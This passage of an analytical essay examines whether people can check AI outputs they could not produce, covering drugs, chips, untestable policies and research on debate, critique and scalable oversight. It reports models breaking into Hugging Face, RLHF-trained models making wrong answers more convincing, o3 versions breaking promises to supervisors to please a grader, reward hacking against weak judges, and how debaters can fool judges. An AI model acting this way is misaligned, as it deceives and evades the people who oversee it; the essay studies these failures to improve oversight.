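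The reliance view fits less well when an AI acts on its own. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The relevant decision was to run the models with enough freedom to do this. People made that decision before there was any output to check, rather than by looking at a plan for the break-in and choosing to use it.

### Whether competition removes the choice

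Yudkowsky's side can reply that relying on unchecked work isn't much of a choice if no firm can afford to check. In the tax example, a rival that skips the review could cut its price by $50 and still make $30 per return. If the careful firm matched that price, it would lose $10 per return. Firms that check would go out of business even if every manager preferred to be careful. Employees at the leading AI companies told Mills that they fear executives will put profits above safety.

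Catalini and colleagues apply similar reasoning to countries. They assume that each country wants to maximise

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability,

where ψ says how much the rival's strength matters. If safety work slows progress, each country does best by doing as little of it as possible, whatever the other does. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off if both held back.

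However, the formula leads countries to neglect safety mostly because it has no term for disaster. Even a country that didn't care about its rival, with ψ equal to zero, would neglect safety just as much, because only its own capability would count. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misaligned AI is a prospective one. Leaders who believed that the next model had a 10% chance of killing them would calculate differently. The pressure to race therefore depends heavily on what the competitors believe. This would only slightly reassure Yudkowsky, who thinks a single group with the wrong beliefs is enough to end the world.

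Liability can reverse the pressure to skip checking in ordinary markets. If the tax firm had to cover half of its clients' losses, it would earn nothing on an unchecked return and still earn $40 on a checked one. A careful firm could then undercut a careless one. Catalini and colleagues recommend strict liability, mandatory insurance and audit trails for this reason, and they expect AI companies to eventually compete over who can insure their results most cheaply.

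Liability works much less well for catastrophes. A company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that, even if it does $100 billion of damage, and if everyone is dead, nobody can sue. Compulsory insurance helps somewhat because the company pays in advance, but an insurer has to be able to estimate the odds and pay the claims. For the outputs that worry Yudkowsky most, rules that apply before the outputs are used are more promising than damages afterwards. Drug companies, for example, don't gain by skipping clinical trials if the law keeps untested drugs off the market.

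Some people in the industry now want rules of this kind. Huxiu reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that the US Congress require a cooling-off period of 60 to 90 days for newly trained breakthrough models, during which companies couldn't use them to develop the next generation. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, according to Mills. Companies that all have to wait don't fall behind one another, but a US law wouldn't by itself bind a laboratory in China. The wait also has to be long enough for researchers to find and fix what is wrong, and the employees who spoke to Mills disagree about whether the problem can be fixed.

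## Which valuable outputs contain something their users cannot check

A compulsory wait helps only if people can use the time to check something, so it matters which valuable outputs they can check. Recent chips and drugs show that people can often check outputs they couldn't have produced, contrary to the pessimistic claim that the best outputs can't be checked because people can't produce them. Other outputs are hard to check for reasons that have little to do with novelty.

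### Four things a user may lack

When people say they can't check an output, they may mean that they lack any of these:

- the ability to produce it themselves
- an understanding of why it works
- a way to confirm that it works
- the ability to foresee what else it does

The first public operations under ether, in 1846, show that people can check that a method works without being able to explain it. The surgeons hadn't discovered the method and didn't know how it worked, and science still has no full explanation of general anaesthetics. But the surgeons could confirm within minutes that the ether worked, because the patient lay still. Other effects of anaesthetics were much harder to foresee. Chloroform, which doctors took up the next year, worked just as visibly but sometimes stopped a healthy patient's heart.

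People can also produce and understand something without being able to confirm that it works. A couple can write a thirty-year savings plan and understand every line of it, but they won't know for thirty years whether it worked.

Yudkowsky argues that because people couldn't have come up with an AI's plan themselves, they can't work out all the plan's consequences. This inference is weaker when people can test the output, because a test that shows whether it works usually also reveals some of its other effects.

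Some outputs are much harder to check than others, even within one subject. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, points out that some checks on AI-assisted university mathematics are easy and limited in scope, while others need nearly as much skill as doing the work. For example, a student who can't find an integral can still check an AI's answer by differentiating it. But to judge the assumptions in an AI's model of an epidemic, the student needs much of the knowledge required to build one.

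The table sorts outputs by the best check available before anyone relies on them.

| Best check available | Example | Time needed | What users still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | A formal proof | Minutes or hours | Very little, if the statement is right |
| Quick, cheap test | A radio chip | Hours to simulate, months to make and measure | Ageing and rare faults |
| Slow, costly test | A drug | Often ten years or more | Rare or late side effects |
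| No test before commitment | A sudden currency reform | Known only afterwards | Most of what makes it worth doing |

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis belongs in the top row. Almost all of its value as a theorem can be checked, although hardly anyone understood the argument when Lean verified it.

### Chips that their designers cannot explain

A phone's radio chip contains shaped pieces of metal that steer and filter signals. Engineers usually design these pieces by adjusting familiar shapes, such as spirals, from a library. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes a different method developed by Vinay Chenna, a doctoral student at the University of Southern California. Chenna's program divides the chip into a grid of pixels on up to seven layers of metal. Starting from an ordinary shape, it adds or removes a pixel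 at random and simulates the circuit. It keeps the change if performance improves and undoes it otherwise. After thousands of attempts, the layout looks like a QR code.

A commercial manufacturer has made these chips using its standard process. Chenna's power amplifiers, which drive a device's antenna, reached over 30% power efficiency on chips smaller than a grain of rice. With this method, designing a chip takes two weeks or less instead of six months to a year. Chenna can't explain why the shapes work, and neither can the project's supervisor, Hossein Hashemi, who has designed such chips by hand for nearly 30 years.

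Chenna's program is a guided random search, which Gruet distinguishes from machine learning, but machine learning produces equally puzzling layouts. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (2024), from Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University, reports a machine-learning method that produces designs in minutes. In The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*, Sengupta says of such structures that "humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better".

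These outputs are novel and valuable, but their users cannot produce them by hand and do not understand why they work. A phone maker can mostly ignore this, because it can measure whether a chip provides the amplification it wants at the frequency it wants, and a failed design wastes only a chip.

Simulation is the easiest test, but it isn't always enough. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026), which presents an AI method for laying out radio circuit boards, warns against relying on simulation alone to validate designs for manufacturing or safety-critical use. It also calls for physical tests, manufacturing checks and specialist review. These are routine in electronics, so although they slow the work down, most of the value can still be checked.

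The missing understanding becomes a problem when a design fails. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, say that engineers have no established way to find out why a pixelated design fails or how to fix it. They tried a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, without a calculator or other tools. They gave it each layout as rows of text characters and asked it to describe the layout as an ordinary electrical circuit, which a designer could then inspect.

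Claude correctly identified which pieces of metal were connected in all 22 layouts, but its frequency estimates for features of the response were about 16% too low, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 gigahertz. The researchers then gave it seven designs that had missed their specifications, and allowed it to change at most twelve of the 324 tiles in each and run five simulations. It improved all seven and brought five within specification.

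So people may recover some understanding afterwards, with help from another AI. The repairs worked without a fully correct explanation because a simulation showed whether each change had helped. An explanation that is 16% off would be much more worrying if it were the only evidence that a design was safe.

### Algorithms

An algorithm can be even easier to check than a chip. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and an automatic test scores them. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method known since 1969. Anyone can check the new method by expanding the algebra and comparing the result with the ordinary formula.

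Another AlphaEvolve program helps assign jobs to computers in Google's data centres. Google says it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity worldwide. No proof could establish that figure, because it depends on which jobs people submit. But Google could test the program on records of past jobs and then measure what happened after switching it on. If it had performed badly, the company could have gone back to the old program.

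In both cases, people can check nearly everything they want from the algorithm, partly because they chose a goal that is easy to score, such as using fewer multiplications. An algorithm that decides which news stories people should see is harder to score.

### Drugs that take years to test

A drug's designers can measure in a few days how tightly it binds to a protein, but finding out whether it helps patients takes much longer. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety in a small number of people, phase 2 trials look for signs of benefit, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or another treatment in a larger group.

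Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Emerging Pharmaceutical Technologies*, the drug entered phase 1 in 2022, about 30 months after the AI identified the target. In a later trial, the amount of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres on a daily dose of 60 milligrams and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres on placebo.

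This result is encouraging, but the trial was small. It divided 71 patients equally among three dosing schedules and a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, so each average comes from about 18 people. Rare adverse events included liver toxicity, diarrhoea and low potassium. If a side effect affects one patient in a hundred, a group of 18 has only about a one in six chance of including a case. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had given rentosertib to the first patient in a phase 3 trial. Four years after the first human tests, nobody knows whether the drug works well enough to prescribe.

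Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is further along. World Pharma Today describes it as developed using AI. PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* reports 16-week results from two phase 3 trials. In one, 71.4% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 32.1% on apremilast, an existing drug, and 10.7% on placebo. In the other, the figures were 69.2%, 29.7% and 12.6%.

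In a direct comparison, the pill also cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, against 14% for its closest rival, Sotyktu, as pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve the pill.

The trials also provided evidence about side effects, which nobody could have obtained by examining the molecule alone. Pharmaphorum reports that patients in the direct comparison tolerated zasocitinib about as well as Sotyktu. The phase 3 results cover nearly 3,000 patients. Even if all of them had taken the drug, the chance of seeing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000 would have been only about one in four.

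Many AI-discovered drugs fail these tests. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites one for the nerve disease ALS that didn't get beyond an early trial. *AI in Drug Discovery* adds REC-994, for which the company Recursion reported limited efficacy. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, close to 90% of AI-discovered molecules pass phase 1, compared with a historical 40–65%, but only about 40% pass phase 2, roughly the historical average.

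Multiplying these rates gives an AI-discovered molecule about a 36% chance of passing both phases, up from 16% to 26%. That is a useful improvement, but such a drug straight from the laboratory would still probably not work well enough or not be safe enough. The estimate is also rough, because only 75 such molecules had entered trials since 2015, and 67 were still in trials in 2023.

The early advantage may have little to do with AI finding things that people couldn't, and a drug can be very valuable without being especially novel. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the argument that most AI projects work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that a celebrated early AI project, which designed molecules to block a protein called DDR1, drew heavily on what chemists already knew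 about that target.

Almost all of a drug's value can eventually be checked, apart from rare and delayed effects, but the checking reduces that value. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the average for the three phases of cancer trials at 10.8 years and $670.8 million, including the cost of failures. Patients who could have benefited from the drug during those years lose that benefit.

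### Decisions that nobody can try first

On the evening of 8 November 2016, India's government announced that its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These made up about 86% of the country's cash by value. One aim was to destroy illegal wealth, on the theory that people with large hoards of undeclared cash would not dare take it to a bank. The government couldn't test this in one state first without prompting people elsewhere to get rid of their notes. In 2018 India's central bank reported that 99.3% of the withdrawn money had come back.

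This plan was hard to check because it depended on how more than a billion people would respond to a surprise, not because it took superhuman intelligence to devise. India had already withdrawn large notes in 1946 and 1978. An AI could have proposed the same reform. Experts could have checked how many notes the presses could print each day, but they could not have tested the central assumption that the hoarders would stay away from the banks.

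Military plans have the same difficulty, and an enemy is also trying to make them fail. In 1914 Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks and then turn on Russia. Its staff officers had worked out detailed railway timetables, and the trains delivered the armies largely on schedule, but the war lasted more than four years. The officers could check the timetables but not what the French, British and Russian armies would do, and most of the plan's value depended on that.

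A judgement that a new AI system is safe is another output that users can't fully check. A company can run thousands of tests on the system, and good results are evidence. But the company wants to know how the system will behave when it has real power to do harm, and it can't fully observe that before giving the system such power. The people who ran the models that broke into Hugging Face found out what those models would do with that much freedom only by running them. If the judgement has to cover situations unlike any test, most of its value lies in the part nobody has checked.

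Evidence can still help with these decisions. Economists could study India's earlier withdrawals, and generals run war games. Governments can also introduce many reforms region by region or reverse them if they go badly, so those reforms belong in the group with slow tests. The last row of the table contains only decisions that take effect everywhere at once or can't be undone.

These examples count against the claim's first two links. Chenna's chips are easy to check despite being novel. India's 2016 reform was almost impossible to check in advance, even though the country had tried a similar one in 1978. Still, an untestable decision is harder to judge when it has no precedent. People assessing the 2016 reform could at least look at what happened the first time.

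### Whether the largest effects need an untestable plan

The structural view holds only if the most transformative outputs are mainly ones that nobody can test before using them. A pivotal act is almost by definition one of these. But many of the largest changes in history came from things people could test first. Engineers could confirm that a transistor amplified a signal as soon as they built one, and chemists could try a new way of making fertiliser in one factory before anyone built a hundred.

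Small gains also compound. If each new design makes a process 1% more efficient, 70 of them double its efficiency. An AI that produced thousands of modest improvements to chips, drugs and software could transform an economy without anyone having to accept a plan they couldn't test.

Even some plans for the whole world can be tested in parts. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1966, health workers in eastern Nigeria didn't have enough vaccine for everyone, so they vaccinated the people around each known case, and the outbreak stopped. Campaigns elsewhere adopted the method, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Health workers could see whether the method was working in one district before relying on it in the next.

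The size of an effect therefore matters less than whether people can divide the plan into parts that are useful by themselves. Smallpox eradication can be divided this way because the virus can't read the plan and prepare for it. A plan to stop every rival AI company probably can't, since those companies would respond as soon as they saw the first step. If Yudkowsky is right that the world needs such a plan soon, then people can't test the output that matters most to him, however many good chips and drugs AI produces.

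Relying on many small steps leaves two difficulties. One is that checking each step doesn't check their combined effect. Each car sold in 1960 could pass a road test that didn't measure what a billion cars would do to the climate. Societies have usually had decades to notice such effects and respond. If AI produced a century's worth of inventions in five years, each might pass its own test while their combined effect arrived too fast for anyone to react.

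The other is that a series of checkable steps can lead to a step that people can't check. Christiano expects AI to help with alignment research in pieces that people can judge. Even if they judge every piece correctly and use the results to build a much more capable system, somebody then has to decide whether to run it. The earlier work may make that decision much safer, but it still depends on how the pieces behave together in a system that nobody has used before.

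### What today's successes leave out

AI's record so far contains many more outputs from the top of the table than from the bottom, partly because of how developers train it. They often have a model attempt a task many times, then train it to produce more outputs like the ones that pass a check. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* argues that recent gains are therefore concentrated in fields with easy and reliable checks, such as mathematics with known answers and code that comes with tests.

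An experiment in the same paper shows why a poor check holds training back. Researchers hid a program made of four simple steps and generated many candidate programs. One judge ran each candidate on eight examples and counted the matching answers. The other scored only surface features, such as which steps appeared. A random candidate matched 8% of the examples on average. When each judge chose from 2,048 candidates, the one that ran the programs reached 83% and the superficial one reached only 10%. The superficial judge had done better with 512 candidates, because the longer list contained more bad programs that happened to look good.

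In a larger version of the experiment, the superficial judge's results levelled off instead of collapsing, so more searching doesn't always make them worse. But in the paper's mathematical model, which assumes the judge's errors are random, a judge whose scores correlate 0.5 with true quality needs nearly 600 candidates to match what a perfect check gets from 10. If the only check is a ten-year trial, a developer can't run anywhere near 600 trials.

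Drug discovery seems to show the same pattern. AI-discovered molecules do unusually well in phase 1 trials, and chemists have plenty of data on whether a molecule dissolves or damages the liver. In phase 2, those molecules do only about as well as other molecules, and chemists have far less data on which proteins matter in a disease. Other explanations are possible, including the choice of well-understood targets.

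Developers trained the AI systems behind the proofs and chips of 2025 and 2026 on checkable tasks. These results can therefore mislead optimists into thinking that people can check nearly everything valuable that AI produces. They provide little evidence about how checkable AI's outputs will be once it is equally good at economic policy.

It can also mislead pessimists. A system that proves theorems no mathematician can prove may be much weaker at military strategy, where it has had few chances to learn from results. How much weaker depends on how well skill at checkable tasks carries over to uncheckable ones, and the case of drugs is only weak evidence that it carries over slowly.

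Good outputs that nobody can check are also less likely to appear in the record. Suppose a company follows an AI's advice to buy a competitor and prospers. It can't rerun the year without the purchase, so it may never know whether it prospered because the advice was good or because market conditions were favorable.

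## How well people judge AI work beyond their own ability, alone and with AI help

When an output has no certificate and nobody can test it first, somebody has to read it and decide whether to trust it. To study how well people do this, researchers need work that is too hard for the judges but whose quality the researchers already know. They usually make the work hard enough by giving the judges very little time, hiding information from them, or picking judges who don't know the subject. These setups differ from judging an AI more capable than every expert, so the experiments are better for comparing methods than for predicting how well any method will eventually work.

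### Judges working alone

AI companies often train models on human approval. People rate a model's answers, a second program called a *reward model* learns to predict the ratings, and the company trains the model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how this training affects people's ability to judge the answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They could consult the passage and a model's argument. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

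The training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes more convincing. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of bad programs that students accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The programming task shows how this can happen without any intent to deceive. In a pilot study, students typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, its wrong programs often passed the students' tests, although the model had never seen them. The programs had also become harder to read, so the students relied on those tests even more.

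In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the experiment's code. During training on the reading task, the code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never received the passages. When they fixed these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They retested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human evaluation.

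The 2024 results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training. They may, by accident, be better evidence about the case that worries Yudkowsky, in which whoever grades the work can't tell whether it is right. The match is imperfect, though, because the model in the experiment usually couldn't have known the right answer either. A very capable AI might know it and find that being right is the easiest way to get approval.

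Later studies also found people to be unreliable checkers, including in their own fields. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. After seeing the AI's ratings, they changed their own in only 21% of cases when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated answers from language models relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, which an AI can easily supply even when its answer is wrong.

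### Persuasion and pleasing the grader

An AI might also argue for its work better than any person could. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with a person or an AI trying to persuade them. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight paid hours to prepare. They moved opinion by 8.3 points out of 100, and AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more.

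Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 90 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it tied with debaters who had by then received extra coaching. A person judging an AI's work can impose the same limits, though a complicated design may need a long explanation.

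The experiments dealt with opinions about policy, which have no correct answers to check against, so they don't show that AI can persuade people to believe a false proof. But they weaken the hope that reviewers can check AI work by questioning the AI until they are satisfied, because reviewers will probably be satisfied somewhat too easily.

Whether an AI uses such skills to get bad work approved depends partly on what its training taught it to aim for. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the program grading its work rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned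 the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the copies could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded, even when its developers wanted something else. The tendency to side with the grader also grew on some other tasks, but not all.

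These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. They are still relevant to checking because a model that aims for approval can produce an adversarial output without any hostile plan. Where the grader can't recognise good work, such a model produces whatever the grader mistakes for it. It does good work on tasks the grader can check, so a clean record on those tasks doesn't show whether a model aims for approval or aims to do the job well.

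### Critique and debate

Researchers have developed several ways for a weaker judge to supervise a stronger AI, usually with help from other AI systems. They call this *scalable oversight*, because the help should improve along with the AI being supervised.

In critique, the simplest method, one AI produces an answer, another looks for flaws in it, and the judge checks only the flaws that the second AI reports. As Christiano stressed in his exchange with Wentworth, a flaw is often easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, review earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics sometimes reported problems that didn't exist, so the judge still has to check. In one of those studies, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise, but they were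 also better critics.

In debate, the first AI can answer back. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI submits a large change to a company's software:

1. A second AI claims that one function in the new code returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The first AI goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
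3. The second disputes a single step, which uses a function from a shared library.
4. The first cites the library's documentation.
5. The second replies that the company runs a different version of the library.

The judge now only has to look up which version the company runs, so even someone who couldn't have written or followed the change can settle the argument about it.

Debate can work for much longer chains of reasoning than anyone could read. Suppose two AIs disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the value at the halfway point. If they agree there, the disagreement starts in the second half, and otherwise it starts in the first. Twenty such questions narrow the disagreement to one step, which the judge can check by hand.

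Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and proved a much more general result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle the same very large class of problems as the interactive proofs in Fischer's proposal.

The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. At least one debater has to argue for the true answer, and the judge has to get the last small question right. The 2018 theorem also assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. Real AI systems have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

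### Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

An AI might falsely claim that a certain 600-digit number is prime, meaning that only 1 and the number itself divide it exactly. It could split this into a thousand smaller claims, each that there are no other divisors in a particular range. An opposing AI can run a quick test which shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the smaller claims must be false. But the test doesn't reveal the divisors. If neither AI can find them, the opponent doesn't know which claim to attack, and if it picks one at random, it will probably pick a true one and lose.

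In this case the judge could run the same quick test. Most arguments allow no such test, and the opponent may have only a well-founded suspicion that something is wrong. Researchers call these cases *obfuscated arguments*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that they arose naturally in an earlier experiment. In the theory of debate, they are the closest match to Yudkowsky's worry about a plan too complicated for anyone to find its flaw.

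Brown-Cohen and colleagues' solution is for the opponent, called the estimator, to give a probability that each part of the argument is true instead of having to find the flaw. The first AI, the prover, then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. For the 600-digit number, the estimator could give every part a probability of 99.8%, which matches two false parts in a thousand. The prover can't locate the divisors either, so it can't show that any of the probabilities is wrong, and it loses.

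Some correct arguments also lose. If the number were prime, all thousand parts would be true, but the argument would still depend on the difference between 99.8% and 100%. The theorem guarantees a win for an honest prover only if it can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion still holds after small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Against a false argument, an honest estimator can win on average whether or not the argument is stable, and it needs only about as much computing power as the prover.

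When this method fails, it tends to reject good outputs rather than accept bad ones. That is the right way to fail if a mistake could be catastrophic, but it means people get less from the AI. The main theorem also needed checking. An earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

### Questioning an AI that forgets the last question

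Interactive proofs, such as the cola test, don't need a truthful AI on the judge's side. But the classic theorems about them apply only to computations whose inner workings the judge can inspect, and many useful questions depend on human judgement, such as whether a lawyer would say that a given email breaks the law. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that no efficient method can check every computation that relies on such judgements.

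Their own method works when the conclusion doesn't depend on just a few of those answers. Suppose an AI reads 100,000 emails and reports that more than half break company rules, when the true figure is 40%. To support its report, it must have misjudged at least 10,000 emails, or 10%. A person who checks 50 at random has about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one mistake.

This works only if the AI commits to all its answers before it knows which ones the person will check. Otherwise it could answer those honestly and lie about the rest. In Guan and colleagues' solution, the person saves the AI's state, asks a question, and restores the saved state before asking the next one, so the AI answers each question without knowing about the others. The guarantee fails if the AI can leave itself notes that restoring the state doesn't erase.

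In a test with a program that recognises handwritten digits, the checker had to use the program only about 76 times to verify computations that used it up to 67 million times. Because the overhead was large, checking was faster than redoing the work only when a computation used the program more than about seven million times.

The condition that the conclusion not depend on a few answers excludes many of the questions people have about safety. A microbe with 5,000 harmless genes is still dangerous if one other gene spreads antibiotic resistance, and checking 50 of its genes at random would find that gene only about 1% of the time.

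### People as judges of debates

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) explains that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but that without this advantage it wasn't consistently better than letting judges answer directly. Debate may have helped in the first case mostly because the debaters quoted the hidden text, which doesn't help a judge who can already see everything but doesn't understand it.

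Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated questions about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, and each wrote up to 300 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the topic. The share of judges who chose the correct one of two statements rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer, accuracy didn't improve. Weighted votes by several judges were the most accurate, and their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

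Debate therefore helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but their 57.6% accuracy was not much better than guessing. That is too low to justify releasing a microbe on a judge's approval. More time and better-informed judges would presumably help, but even the education experts, working in their own field, missed more than half of the planted errors.

Debaters can also exploit readers' cognitive biases. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to name the culprit in a detective story after reading a debate between two AIs. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to include jargon, logical fallacies or extra words, or to keep returning to its opening facts. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was accusing the right person.

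Liu and colleagues used only rewrites that had already swayed at least one of six AI models, so a typical rewrite probably has a smaller effect. But training a debater to win would also select for whatever sways judges. The benefit Carro and colleagues found is only about twice the effect Liu and colleagues measured. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the effect of rhetoric clearly isn't minor. An honest debater can use the same devices, which might cancel some of the effect but wouldn't help the judge understand the evidence.

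A debate can even mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict. Suppose an AI has to show that a vaccine is safe, and it is. The AI could win with trials from any of five manufacturers, but it uses only those from one, and the judge comes away thinking well of that company, though every statement was true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, prove in a mathematical model that a debater can keep adding extra information of this sort without reducing its chance of winning, and that the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose comparing a debater's statements across rounds to catch a persistent slant. This limits the strategy they studied, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge will learn nothing beyond the verdict.

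### AI judges and how far they can reach

People can't read millions of debates, so developers want weaker AI models to do much of the judging. Carro and colleagues found AI judges less reliable than people. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Both models already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate could raise their accuracy less than it could raise people's.

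Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was right. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mostly by making the judge accept fewer wrong solutions. It didn't help in the two pairs where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting mistakes. In those pairs, the judge also did less checking of its own when it had a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single good critique gave most of the benefit. The pattern is promising, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

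A critic good enough to help may have to be as capable as the AI it checks, and developers may trust it no more than they trust that AI. Training the two against each other is meant to solve this by rewarding the critic for exposing the other's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge whose verdicts set its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that an answer was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

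Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy with the critic also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more because developers who can't measure accuracy wouldn't know when to stop. But this worked only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads the players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

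Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well oversight works as the gap in ability grows. They used Elo ratings, the system for ranking chess players, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about one chance in eleven of winning. In each of four games, a weaker AI tried to catch or correctly judge a stronger one. They then calculated the chance that oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap if developers could work in stages, with each trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next.

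The estimated chance of successful oversight was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for finding the hidden killer in a party game, 10.0% for finding deliberate flaws in code and 9.4% for stopping a simulated escape. The chances fell further when the AI being checked was stronger. Debate did best because better judges improved the results, while better debaters gained no advantage over the judge when they argued against each other. The models are now old and the games simple, so the exact figures matter less than the differences between tasks. Even 51.7% is far from what people accept in aviation, where Engels and colleagues cite a limit of one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. They also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

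A warning sign that is easier to obtain is a second model assigning a low probability to the first model's answer. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, so researchers can measure how likely the second model rates the words that the first one wrote. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) used this measure to look for answers that were wrong although the first model was confident. On a set of exam questions, the second model assigned a lower probability to a wrong answer than to a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the same test using the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing.

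The tests covered only small models, and the second model didn't have to be more capable than the first, only different. The second model's surprise at the first model's answers is therefore a useful way to choose which of a million routine answers a person should read. It could be misleading for novel work, because a correct idea that nobody has had before would probably surprise the second model too.

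### Tasks that resist supervision

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a question with no known answer, which is whether the next AI system is safe. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI does research on the next, and the company combines the results into an overall estimate of the risk. They think this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if none of the AI systems were trying to sabotage it.

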